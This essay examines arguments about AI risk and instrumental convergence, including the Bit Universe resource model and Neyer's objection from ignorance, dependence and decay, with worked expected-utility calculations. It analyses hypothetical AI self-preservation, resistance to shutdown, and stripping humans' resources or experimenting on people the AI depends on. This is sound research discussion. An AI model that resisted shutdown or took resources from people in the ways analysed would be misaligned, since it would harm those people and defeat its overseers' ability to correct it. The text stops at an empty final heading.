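# Idealised agent models and AI risk: what changes when information, computation and upkeep have a cost

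## What an idealised agent is and why arguments about AI risk use one

An idealised agent is a model of a decision-maker that leaves out limits every real decision-maker has. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists all use such models, mostly because they are much easier to reason about. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use them in particular to argue that a sufficiently capable AI system, given almost any goal, would try to keep itself running, gather resources and resist interference, and so might come into conflict with people. The mathematical versions of this argument usually describe an agent that knows its world, plans without effort and never wears out. Critics answer that no machine is like that, and some suspect that the alarming conclusion results from leaving out these limits. Judging who is right requires a few terms from decision theory, the mathematical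 study of choice.

### Agents, policies and expected utility

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions. A state is a complete description of the agent's world at one moment, and a policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. Utility is a number that measures how desirable an outcome is.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use a toy problem that has all of these. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. There are two states (tiger on the left, tiger on the right) and three actions: open the left door, open the right door, or listen. The agent scores +10 for finding the reward, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.

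The expected utility of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If the agent has no idea where the tiger is, opening a door has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, while listening has a utility of −1, so it listens. If it hears the tiger on the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.85, but opening the right-hand door still has an expected utility of only 8.5 − 15 = −6.5, so it listens again. If the second sound agrees with the first, the probability reaches about 0.97 and the expected utility of opening the right-hand door rises to about +6.7. When the game goes on indefinitely, with the tiger placed again after each door is opened, the optimal policy (the one with the highest expected value) is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other.

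### The same problem with and without glass doors

If the doors were glass, the agent would never listen. It would look, open the safe door and collect 10 every time. That version of the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP: a model of step-by-step choice in which the agent always sees the full current state. An MDP has four parts: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). The effects of an action may be a matter of chance, but the current state is never in doubt. Rewards that come later usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The value V* of a state under the best policy then satisfies

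V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V*(s′) ], summing over s′

In words, it is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent ends up, for the best available action.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that γ can also be read as the probability of surviving each step. The expected total reward is the same if rewards are not discounted and the run instead has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. An agent in a discounted MDP can therefore be thought of as mortal, with a constant risk of dying that nothing it does can change. Its expected time remaining is the same at every step, which is why a single fixed policy can stay optimal however long the run lasts.

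With wooden doors the problem is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent receives only incomplete or noisy signals of the state. The model gains a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′. In place of the state, the agent works from a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. After each action and observation it updates by Bayes' rule:

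b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b), summing over s

This formula produces the rise from 0.5 to 0.85 to 0.97. The agent does not know where the tiger is, but it knows T and O exactly, so it is never wrong about how accurate its hearing is.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro first set out the argument about AI, without this notation, in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper for a 2008 conference. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would model and improve themselves, clarify their goals and protect them from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

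His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win any more games once someone switches it off, so any action that lets people do that scores very badly by the robot's own measure. The robot has reason to stop them, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving.

One reason to treat the robot as a maximiser of expected utility is that inconsistent preferences waste resources, as Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk*. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel for nothing. A system that can rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such flaws, if the repair doesn't take too many resources, and the limit of that process is a fully rational economic agent. Omohundro thought real systems would start out different from this idealised agent and move towards it.

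The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some instrumental values (things worth having as means to something else) are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which counters the objection that a clever enough machine would want good things.

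Bostrom qualifies his version more than summaries suggest. He disliked the word "drive", since people file their tax returns for good instrumental reasons without feeling any urge to. He also gave less weight to the argument from inconsistency, because an agent that does not expect to meet a cunning bookmaker loses little by having incoherent beliefs and saves itself some thinking. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. One without technology that makes resources easy to gather may not find it worthwhile to gather more, and the presence of similarly powerful rivals complicates these predictions. The thesis applies most strongly to a hypothetical superintelligence, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice the instrumental reasons it has.

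Neither man assumed that machines last for ever. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expected systems to harden themselves physically, store their data redundantly with error detection, and keep copies of themselves in different places. An agent that could not break would need none of these measures. The informal thesis therefore included costs and damage from the beginning, and it was largely the later mathematics that left them out.

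### Why theorists wanted mathematics

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) observed in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that some readers found the informal argument obvious and others found it preposterous. One critic they cite held that intelligent systems would become ethical because cooperation benefits them, and another that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. It is hard to make progress on this disagreement by comparing intuitions. People who use a model at least have to write down what the agent can do, what it gains and what it gives up.

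They also explain why an extremely capable agent is convenient to model. If you play a far stronger chess program, you can predict that it will win even though you can't predict its next move. Likewise, if an agent always finds the best strategy, a theorist can work out the outcome without working out how the agent reaches it. I think this is most of the idealisation's appeal and also the reason to be wary of it, because an analysis that skips how the agent reaches the outcome also skips the time, energy and wear involved.

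In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) addressed a different objection, that talk of power-hungry AI projects human instincts onto machines. A Markov decision process contains no instincts, so a tendency that follows from its structure cannot be a projection. They took optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for "highly intelligent agents" and defined POWER (capitalised to distinguish it from the everyday word) as a measure of how well an agent in a given state can achieve goals on average. They left the step from optimal policies to learned, real-world ones to future work.

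### Four idealisations

Perfect information means that the agent knows the current state of its world and the laws by which actions change it. An agent can know one without the other. For example, the agent at the wooden doors knows the laws but not the current state.

Free computation means that the agent finds the best plan without using any time or energy. The formulas represent this with "max", which selects the best option and subtracts nothing for the work of finding it. In the tiger problem, the agent loses 1 point each time it listens but none for thinking. Yet if a plan has to cover every sequence of sounds the agent might hear, there are 3 possible plans with one step left, 27 with two, 2,187 with three and more than 14 million with four.

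"No entropy" means that the agent and its resources never decay. In physics, entropy is a measure of disorder, but here it loosely means wear, leakage and breakage. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, any resource the agent doesn't use at one time step remains intact at the next. The model does include another kind of loss. In their worked example, the agent can burn an ordered bit of the world for energy, which leaves that bit permanently disordered.

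A fourth idealisation, that the agent stands outside its environment, often accompanies these. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such an agent "dualistic" and compares it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but is not in the game. The player has no parts in the game that could wear out, so the fourth idealisation implies half of the third, that the agent itself does not wear out. It does not imply the other half, that the agent's possessions last, because things the player owns in the game can still decay.

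### An agent can be ignorant and still think for free

A perfectly rational agent need not be all-knowing, because perfect information and unlimited computation are separate assumptions. A chess player sees the whole board and knows every rule but still cannot work out the best move. In the tiger problem, the agent lacks some of the relevant information but can work out the best action given what it knows.

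Maximising expected utility requires only one idealisation, unlimited computation. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gives the formula for an agent that starts with probabilities over what it might sense, learns as it goes, and picks the action with the highest expected utility over N steps. The formula accounts for uncertainty, but with S possible sensory inputs and A possible actions, a straightforward calculation takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N operations. For ten inputs, ten actions and ten steps, that is 10^21. Demski and Garrabrant make the same distinction between information and computation with a video-game player who may be unsure which game he is playing but always knows how a given game would respond to given button presses.

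An expected-utility maximiser may know very little, so one can object that no real system could calculate as much as it does, but not that no real system could know as much.

Removing an idealisation does not always make an agent less dangerous. In a slide from his 2011 talk *Minds Making Minds*, Omohundro claims that every limited AI will want to improve itself, while fully rational systems "have no need" to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise suggest that their model leaves out incentives that limited agents might have, such as a reason to acquire computing power. So at least one drive on Omohundro's list, self-improvement, seems to belong only to limited agents.

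### Which models make which assumptions

The table compares the resource model, the MDP theorems, a POMDP solved exactly, and AIXI. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

| Model | Knows the state | Knows the laws | Computes for free | No decay | Stands outside its world |
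|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource model (Benson-Tilsen and Soares) | Yes | Yes, and they involve no chance | Yes | Yes, for unused resources | Yes |
| MDP theorems (Turner and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, chance allowed | Yes | Not assumed: states can include damage or shutdown | Yes |
| POMDP solved exactly (Kaelbling and colleagues) | No | Yes, chance allowed | Yes | Not assumed: the laws can include damage | Yes |
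| AIXI (Demski and Garrabrant) | No | No | Yes, and no computer could run it | Not assumed of the world, but its policy cannot be damaged | Yes |

Going down the table, the agent first loses its incorruptible stores, then its view of the state, then its knowledge of the laws. Every agent in the table still has free computation and a position outside the world. An objection to perfect information alone therefore does not apply to AIXI, while an objection to free computation applies to all four agents.

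The "not assumed" entries concern only the world the agent acts on. In all four models, nothing that happens can change the rule by which the agent chooses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) states explicitly that nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. AIXI does not know which world it is in, but it considers only a certain class of worlds. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a world containing a second AIXI falls outside the class the first one considers, so the usual guarantees about its learning no longer apply.

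Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that assuming a system can maximise expected utility amounts to assuming that it is "more or less omniscient", and that their model may be of little help in predicting which strategies a limited algorithm would actually find. They can represent the agent's death only by adding a special rule that none of its actions have any effect in certain states of the world, a solution they call somewhat ad hoc.

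## A model in which agents strip every region of its resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built their resource model around the narrow question of whether a powerful agent that cares nothing about people would leave them alone. The proofs take a few lines each, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected the theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. That simplicity makes it fairly easy to see what each idealisation contributes.

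### Regions, resources and a perfect planner

The model's universe consists of n separate regions. At each time step, each region is in one of a finite set of states, and the agent picks one action for it. A deterministic transition function gives the region's next state from its current state and that action. No region directly affects another.

The agent also holds a pool of resources. At each step it allocates as much of the pool as it likes among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. It gets back some set of resources from each region, which may be larger or smaller than what it put in. The pool R at the next step is

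R(t+1) = (R(t) − everything allocated) ∪ everything the regions return

A resource can be almost anything that gives the agent more options. A technology is a resource that lets the agent turn some resources into others. The model represents space travel by giving the agent's actions no effect in a distant region until the agent has obtained and spent whatever the journey requires.

The agent's utility is the sum of a separate utility for each region, and only the final state counts. A strategy is a complete list of actions and allocations, ending when the agent halts. It is feasible if the agent always has the resources that its actions call for. One line then defines the agent:

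A = argmax, over all feasible strategies, of U(final state)

"Argmax" picks the option that makes a quantity largest. The agent consists only of this operation and has no reasoning process, memory or body.

The model divides the universe into regions so that it can describe an agent that wants a region only as a means to something elsewhere. Real physics has no such borders, as the paper acknowledges. The model also adds up utilities region by region, which excludes an agent that wants two regions to match. The paper nevertheless calls its assumptions "very general". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers them substantial and argues that results that depend on them can give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations. Tarsney seems right about the regions, although the model's idea of a resource is very general.

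### Cheap lunches and three theorems

An action is null if the agent gets back at most the resources it put in. The agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility, so it acts there only to serve its goals in other regions.

A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that may require resources but always returns them, and at some point yields something extra. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that requires no resources. The paper's example of a cheap lunch is making solar panels, which uses energy at first and returns it later. Strictly speaking, the definition excludes this example, because each action must return everything that went into it, and the early steps of making a panel do not. The example works only if the whole project counts as one time step.

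By Theorem 1, if an agent is indifferent to a region and has an optimal strategy that leaves enough resources free for a cheap lunch there, then at least one optimal strategy takes a non-null action in that region. The proof adds the cheap lunch to the original strategy. The lunch borrows only free resources and returns them, so the rest of the plan can go ahead unchanged. Every region the agent cares about ends up in the same state, so the new strategy is also optimal. A free lunch borrows nothing, so the agent can add one to any plan.

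This shows only that the agent would lose nothing by taking the resources. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it must take some. Let u be the best result the agent can achieve in all the other regions without drawing on this one. If a cheap lunch in this region would provide the resources for a plan that achieves more than u, every optimal strategy takes a non-null action in the region. A strategy with only null actions there gets no resources from the region, so it can't do better than u elsewhere, and an agent indifferent to the region has nothing to gain within it.

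Theorem 3 covers agents that do care about the region. Let Δu be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If taking the region's resources would let the agent increase utility elsewhere by more than Δu, every optimal strategy still takes some of them, because the gain exceeds anything the agent could lose in the region.

The theorems do not show that agents would strip a region of its resources. A single non-null action satisfies them, and it need not harm anyone. Buying zinc from the region's inhabitants would count, since the agent gains zinc. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power or resources to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. In the resource paper, the support for behaviour this extreme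 comes from a worked example and the authors' comments on it.

### The Bit Universe

In the Bit Universe example, every region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also flip one bit in each region from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which uses one unit of energy. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

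Suppose there are two regions of two bits each. People live in region h, which starts as 1 1 and has weight 0, so the agent is indifferent to it. Region a starts as 0 0 and has weight 1. The agent starts with no energy.

| Step | What the agent does | Region h | Region a | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 1 | 0 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Burns a bit of h | X 1 | 0 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Burns the other bit of h and flips a bit of a | X X | 1 0 | 1 |
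| 3 | Flips the other bit of a | X X | 1 1 | 0 |

This plan has a utility of 2. If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn one bit of a to flip the other, which gives a utility of 1. Burning only one bit of h also gives 1, because one unit of energy powers only one flip. Every optimal strategy therefore destroys both bits of h. In the terms of Theorem 2, u is 1, and a free lunch in h provides the resources for a plan with a utility of 2.

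Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove something similar for regions of any size. If the other regions start with at least as many zeros between them as h has bits, every optimal strategy burns all of h, or all but one bit. Suppose a plan ended with two bits of h unburned and a 0 left in a region the agent cares about. The plan wouldn't be optimal, because the agent could use a few more steps to burn one of those bits and turn the 0 into a 1. If no zeros were left, the agent must have burned a useful bit outside h, and it should have burned one from h instead.

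Now suppose the agent does care about h, and values each 1 there at w. Leaving h alone gives a utility of 1 + 2w, while stripping it still gives 2, so the agent spares the region if w is more than ½. (Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, because Δu is 2w.) The paper's claim that the agent "does not leave region h alone" whatever its values are is therefore too strong, since an agent that cares enough about h will leave it alone if h is already the way the agent wants it.

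The underlying worry still holds after this correction. Suppose region h starts as 0 0 and its residents like it that way. If w is below 1, the agent burns both bits of h and spends the energy on region a. If w is above 1, it burns both bits of a and sets h to 1 1. The residents lose their zeros in both cases. In the second, this happens because the agent cares a great deal about their region but not about what they want for it.

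In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad objects that the weights are taken as given. Designers would presumably choose them, and could easily make the weight of the human region large, so that resources would tend to flow towards people. This works if h starts as 1 1 but not if it starts as 0 0. A large weight protects people only if the agent's idea of a good state for the region is close to theirs. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't help to answer whether designers can achieve that. The paper presenting the model asserts that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, but doesn't derive this from the model.

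### Where the idealisations enter

The argmax lets the agent find the best plan without using any resources on computation. In the two-region example the agent hardly needs this, because a crude rule (burn what it doesn't value and use the energy on what it does) also finds the best plan. With ten regions of ten bits and ten time steps, there are 11^100 ways of choosing what to burn, or more than 10^104, but the same rule would still do well. The agent would therefore strip h even without unlimited planning. In a more realistic world, the hard part would be discovering that a region contains something useful and how to extract it, and the argmax gives the agent that knowledge without using any resources.

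The model assumes perfect information in that the agent chooses as if it knew all the transition functions, which determine which strategies are feasible. Uncertainty alone would not necessarily stop the agent from stripping region h. Suppose the agent thinks that each of the two bits in h has an independent 50% chance of yielding energy when burned. It loses nothing by trying, since if it fails it can still burn a bit of a. The expected utility of trying is therefore 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25, compared with 1 for leaving h alone. But if success is worth 2 and failure gets the agent switched off, with a utility of 0, the agent should try only if it thinks success is more likely than failure.

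In the formula for the resource pool, unused resources carry over in full, with no decay or upkeep, so resources are, in the paper's words, "never detrimental". Several proofs depend on this. Theorem 1 requires borrowed resources to be returned intact, so a drill that came back blunt would not qualify. The proof of Theorem 2 takes any resources that a plan put into the region to no effect and leaves them idle instead, which is harmless only if idle resources don't decay. The Bit Universe proof lets the agent run for a few more steps, which is an improvement only if continuing to run uses no resources.

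If these things do take energy, it matters a lot which activity uses it. Suppose the agent must spend one unit of energy to reach h. Both plans are then worth 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Suppose instead that it must spend one unit on its own maintenance before it can flip any bits. If it leaves h alone, it burns one bit of a, uses the energy for maintenance and ends with a utility of 0. If it draws on h, it can maintain itself and still flip one bit, for a utility of 1. The energy needed to get at people's resources therefore weakens the conclusion, but the energy needed for the agent's own upkeep need not, since in this example the agent achieves nothing unless it draws on h.

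The logic of Theorem 2 still holds with costs of either kind. If some feasible plan that draws on the region is better than every plan that doesn't, the optimal plans draw on it. Costs change how often such a plan exists. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of the result, states that agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided that the resources are worth more than they cost to extract.

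The agent is not made of resources and does not occupy any region. The model therefore contains nothing to maintain, and the maintenance charge in the last example had to come from outside it. For the same reason, none of the three theorems is about self-preservation, although the paper's conclusion lists it alongside resource acquisition as something powerful AI systems would have an incentive to pursue. A real machine would face ignorance, wear and dependence on people all at once, and the critic Neyer bases an objection on this combination.

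### Trade, force and leaving people alone

The paper uses the model to answer three optimists. One of them, the physicist Frank Tipler, expected powerful agents to leave humanity alone. In *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), he wrote that AIs, with the whole universe to expand into, would leave the Earth and "never look back", much as most humans left the East African Rift Valley.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can take the Earth's energy as well as the larger supply elsewhere, so Tipler would have to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. They find this implausible because each square metre of land receives around 10^7 joules (roughly 3 kilowatt-hours) of sunlight a day and holds another 10^8 joules (roughly 28 kilowatt-hours) of chemical energy in its biomass.

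The figures come from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), a study of whether self-replicating nanorobots could eat the biosphere. Freitas multiplied about 10 kilograms of biomass per square metre by 10^7 joules per kilogram. Sunlight delivers as much energy in about ten days, and the biomass can be burned only once, so the land is worth more in the long run. Both figures also leave out the energy needed for collection. Freitas assumed that the nanorobots would need around 10^8 joules per kilogram for chemical transformations, ten times what the biomass yields, and doubted that they could convert the whole biosphere using only its chemical energy. They would also give off heat. A conversion slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take some 20 months, and a faster one would be easier to detect.

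Stripping the Earth could still yield a net gain. An agent that wanted fuel or solar power rather than building material would avoid most of the chemical processing, and the authors note that people already extract a surplus from the biosphere. But the theorems require a net gain, and the authors support it only with gross figures and this one comparison.

The agent in the model also acts in every region at every step, so it can easily add the Earth to the regions it strips. It has to divide its resources among regions, but not its attention. Tipler's prediction would be more plausible for an agent that had to choose where to go first.

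The other two optimists, Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, expected intelligent machines to cooperate. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014), Waser restates an argument from 2008 that any agent with enough foresight will realise that selfishness works only until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall similarly argues that an agent's cheating is more likely to be discovered as the number of intelligent minds around it grows, so an agent that plans far ahead has reason to be honest.

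In the resource model, the agent trades as long as trade brings in more than force would. The paper accepts Waser's conclusion for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But a machine with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage would rearrange the human region if it could gain far more by doing so and people couldn't prevent it. Waser reports that Fox and Shulman made the same objection in 2010, and answers that a diverse group of minds outperforms a single immense one, so sociability should win eventually. He concedes that a badly designed intelligence could behave like a sociopath "for long enough to be a problem".

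The economist Henry Thompson (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* about a machine that gives human welfare no weight. In the basic model, the machine wants zinc that people own. It would rather steal the zinc than buy it, but would rather buy it than steal it and be punished. People will punish a theft if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating it. The machine foresees this, so it buys the zinc.

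Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time. If people can't punish the machine but can flee to a rival one, it limits what it takes so that they stay. If they can't flee either, a patient machine still leaves them enough to keep producing, like a ruler who lives off taxes. Even a machine with no long-term stake in humanity may pay for goods in advance, because it can't steal what people haven't made yet. On this analysis, the worst outcome requires a short-sighted machine that people can neither punish nor escape.

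Thompson's machine satisfies the theorems, because taxing people and trading with them both count as non-null actions. The important difference between the two models is that in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, a burned bit never grows back, though their general framework allows for regions where it could. If region h produced new bits for as long as the agent left part of it intact, an agent that lost nothing by waiting might do better to harvest the region than to strip it, at least until it needed nothing more from the people there. Thompson's argument depends on human labour remaining worth more than whatever the machine could do with the same land and materials.

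### The limits the authors concede

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* describes its result as a "partial confirmation" of Omohundro's thesis, and only insofar as the model resembles reality. A reader commenting on *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, an online explanation of the paper, objected to the walkthrough's statement that the thesis had been "proven". The reader argued that a toy model can't prove a claim about the world, and that it remains to be shown how far the result depends on details of the model and how relevant it is to reality. The same reader still expected instrumental convergence to appear in a wide class of toy models and to matter in practice.

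In a passage headed "Bounding the Agent", Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the result carries over to agents with limited computation. If a perfect maximiser would find some way to strip a region, they think a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates one would very likely strip it too, provided it could work out how. The argument depends mostly on that last condition, and the model offers no way to tell when a real system would meet it.

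They guess that limited agents might want to get more computing power, learn logical truths that are hard to compute, and become more rational. The guess is reasonable, because a perfect reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows and so gains nothing from a faster processor or a difficult proof, whereas a limited agent might gain a great deal.

One way to avoid the theorems is to build an agent that "satisfices", Herbert Simon's 1956 term for accepting any plan that passes a certain threshold instead of maximising. With a threshold of 1 in the two-region example, such an agent could leave h alone. It could also strip h, because a plan worth 2 passes too. The authors warn that one sure way to satisfice is to build a powerful assistant that pursues the goal in earnest.

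A second passage, "Embedding the Agent in the Environment", discusses how the agent stands outside the laws that govern everything else in the model. This makes it awkward to represent an agent that improves its own intelligence. The best suggestion in the passage is a rule that the agent's actions take effect only once every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources. Other agents are also hard to represent, because the model can include them only if the agent already has some general way to predict the results of its actions in the regions they occupy. The model could include Waser's villagers with their pitchforks, but the agent would know in advance exactly what they would do. The hope was for a version in which the agent is part of its environment and has to reason about others as powerful as itself. Later theories of embedded agents have taken up this problem.

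## The objection from ignorance, dependence and decay taken together

Mark Neyer accepts the theorems of the resource model but doubts that they describe any machine. In *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2022, he identifies three simplifications by Benson-Tilsen and Soares: the agent knows the whole universe, it owns resources without being made of them, and those resources never decay. He grants that none of these matters much alone. An agent with partial knowledge could treat knowledge as another resource to collect. An agent made of resources would have little to worry about if they lasted forever and it knew where they all were. Decay would at most slow an agent that could foresee every failure.

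Neyer claims that ignorance, dependence and decay interact. A real machine's parts fail, and it needs replacements but doesn't fully know where they come from. If it takes apart the wrong thing, it may stop working. He argues that such an AI might be "extremely gentle", because looking after the agents around it could be the least risky way to keep running.

### Breakdown, boundaries and copies

The most obvious risk to the machine is breakdown, because its parts don't largely repair themselves as an animal's do. An AI may be able to tell that one of its processors has failed, but someone in the data centre has to replace it. Some company must still be making that processor, and trade with the country that makes it must not have collapsed. The same goes for memory chips, cables, batteries, power supplies, cooling pumps and fans.

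Another danger, which Neyer calls self-other boundary risk, is that an AI may misplace the line between itself and everything else in its picture of the world. An AI that needs a power plant shouldn't dismantle it, but it may not know whether it also needs the people who work there. If it draws the boundary too widely, it passes up some resources, loses time and gives others more chance to overtake it or switch it off, but a boundary drawn too narrowly may lead it to destroy something that keeps it running. Neyer suspects that a complex agent can't feasibly compute where its dependencies end. He expects the problem to get worse as the agent grows, because every new possession needs monitoring and the monitors break too. For example, an AI with a faulty gas sensor might plan to extract huge amounts of gas from an empty hole.

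Omohundro expected machines to copy themselves, which might protect them. Neyer replies that a copy in another data centre is a potential competitor, since a hardware fault might change what it pursues. The original could build a kill switch into the copy, but that helps only if the original never goes wrong itself. If each of two copies concludes that the other is damaged, they have no obvious way to settle the disagreement.

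Neyer infers that a careful AI would draw its boundary generously and support all the complex agents around it. On this view, Waser was right that intelligent agents tend towards ethics, but only because they are frail, ignorant and dependent on one another.

Neyer also sketches a better model, in which the AI is a network of interdependent resources, each resource has some chance of breaking each turn, and consulting the AI's map of the world takes time and energy. His network has no loops, although real supply chains do, since power plants need computers and computer factories need power. He doesn't build this model or prove anything about it, so his claim about interaction rests on the examples. Simple arithmetic helps to test it.

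### Decay by itself

In the two-region Bit Universe, an agent that burns both bits of region h can flip two bits in the region it cares about, and an agent that leaves h alone can flip one. Suppose a quarter of the energy spoils before the agent can use it. The agent then flips 1.5 bits on average if it burns h and 0.75 if it doesn't. Spoilage reduces both by the same proportion, so burning h remains twice as good at any rate of spoilage below 100%.

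The result is much the same if the agent is what breaks. Suppose it has a 75% chance of surviving from each step to the next. If it leaves h alone, it makes its only flip at the second step, for an expected utility of 0.75. If it strips h, it makes that flip and another at the third step, for 0.75 + 0.56 = 1.31. Neyer is therefore right that decay alone doesn't protect region h.

### Ignorance and dependence together

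Now suppose that an agent's future is worth V if it leaves a region alone, and that it could gain g by stripping the region. With probability q, the region contains something the agent needs to survive, in which case stripping it leaves the agent with nothing. Stripping blindly has an expected value of

(1 − q) · (V + g)

This is more than V only if q is below g/(V + g). With V = 100 and g = 10, the threshold is about 9%. An agent that puts the probability at 20% expects 88 from stripping blindly and 100 from leaving the region alone.

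The agent could also inspect the region first, strip it if it is safe, and otherwise leave it. If the inspection is perfect and reduces the payoff by c, this option is worth V + (1 − q)g − c, or 108 − c with the same numbers.

| Situation | Leave alone | Strip blindly | Inspect first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The region can't contain anything the agent needs; inspection costs 3 | 100 | 110 | 107 | Strip blindly |
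| It may (q = 0.2), and inspection is free | 100 | 88 | 108 | Inspect |
| It may, and inspection costs 3 | 100 | 88 | 105 | Inspect |
| It may, and inspection costs 9 | 100 | 88 | 99 | Leave alone |

Neyer's claim about combinations holds here. An agent that doesn't know what the region contains, but will never need any of it, strips it. An agent that may need something in the region, but can inspect it at no cost, also strips it unless the inspection finds something vital. The region is safe only when the agent is both ignorant and dependent, and only while an inspection costs more than 8.

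It also depends on how much the agent could gain. If stripping the region would double the value of the agent's future (g = 100), stripping blindly is worth 160, and the agent accepts a one-in-five chance of killing itself. This seems to be a key disagreement between the two sides. Neyer pictures a machine with a lot to lose and little to gain from taking people's resources, while Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine one that could gain far more by rearranging the human region than by trading with it.

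Leaving people alone may be risky too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they will switch the agent off if it leaves them alone. Leaving the region alone is then worth 80, less than the 88 from stripping it blindly. The inspection costing 9, which the agent turned down before, is now its best choice at 95. Neyer acknowledges this risk but answers that people tied to the AI by mutual dependence will be cooperative. That may be true, but then the AI's restraint depends on how people feel about it as well as on its own fragility.

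Neyer expects the AI not only to show restraint but also to actively support the people around it. The same reasoning partly supports this. If the region has a 10% chance of collapsing without help, and help would prevent the collapse, then providing it is worth up to 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 to the agent. The help is a kind of insurance, and the agent would stop providing it on learning that it needed nothing from the region. An AI that relied on a power plant might look after the engineers and neglect everyone else. Needs can also push a machine to take more, and *The convergent dynamic we missed* describes a process in which a machine's components are selected for an expanding set of needs.

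All this assumes that the agent knows how ignorant it is. An AI that puts q at 5% when the true figure is 20% will strip the region if it lacks the resources to check, and in one case out of five it will destroy itself along with whatever was there. Neyer partly acknowledges this when he suggests that large unaligned agents might accidentally kill themselves, but they could kill people first. His own examples of misaligned agents also weaken his argument. Corporations and states depend entirely on people, know much less than they need to and constantly have to replace their parts, yet he blames them for pollution and other harms.

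### What economists say about irreversible decisions

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, usually with a forest in place of the human region. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may hold something valuable, such as useful genetic information. If the owner waits to find out, clearing the forest is worth 140 either way, while keeping it is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Waiting lets the owner pick the better option in each case, which is impossible once the forest has been cleared. Quasi-option value is the value of the information gained by waiting. It exists only when there is uncertainty, the decision is irreversible and the owner can learn more by delaying.

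If the boundary is impossible to compute, as Neyer suggests it may be, an AI could never find out what it depended on and would have no reason to wait for more information. It would either leave the region alone for good or gamble at once, depending on q and the size of the prize.

How the information arrives also matters. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish learning that is independent of development, such as research on the medicinal properties of a forest's plants, from learning that requires some development, such as drilling exploratory wells to see whether there is oil. Independent learning strengthens the case for postponing irreversible development, but if development is the only way to learn, the case for doing some of it gets stronger. An AI might be in the second position, because the easiest way to discover whether it can do without a supplier may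 be to cut the supplier off for a while and see what stops working. If so, its ignorance would give it a reason to experiment on the people it might depend on.

### Would a capable AI solve these problems?

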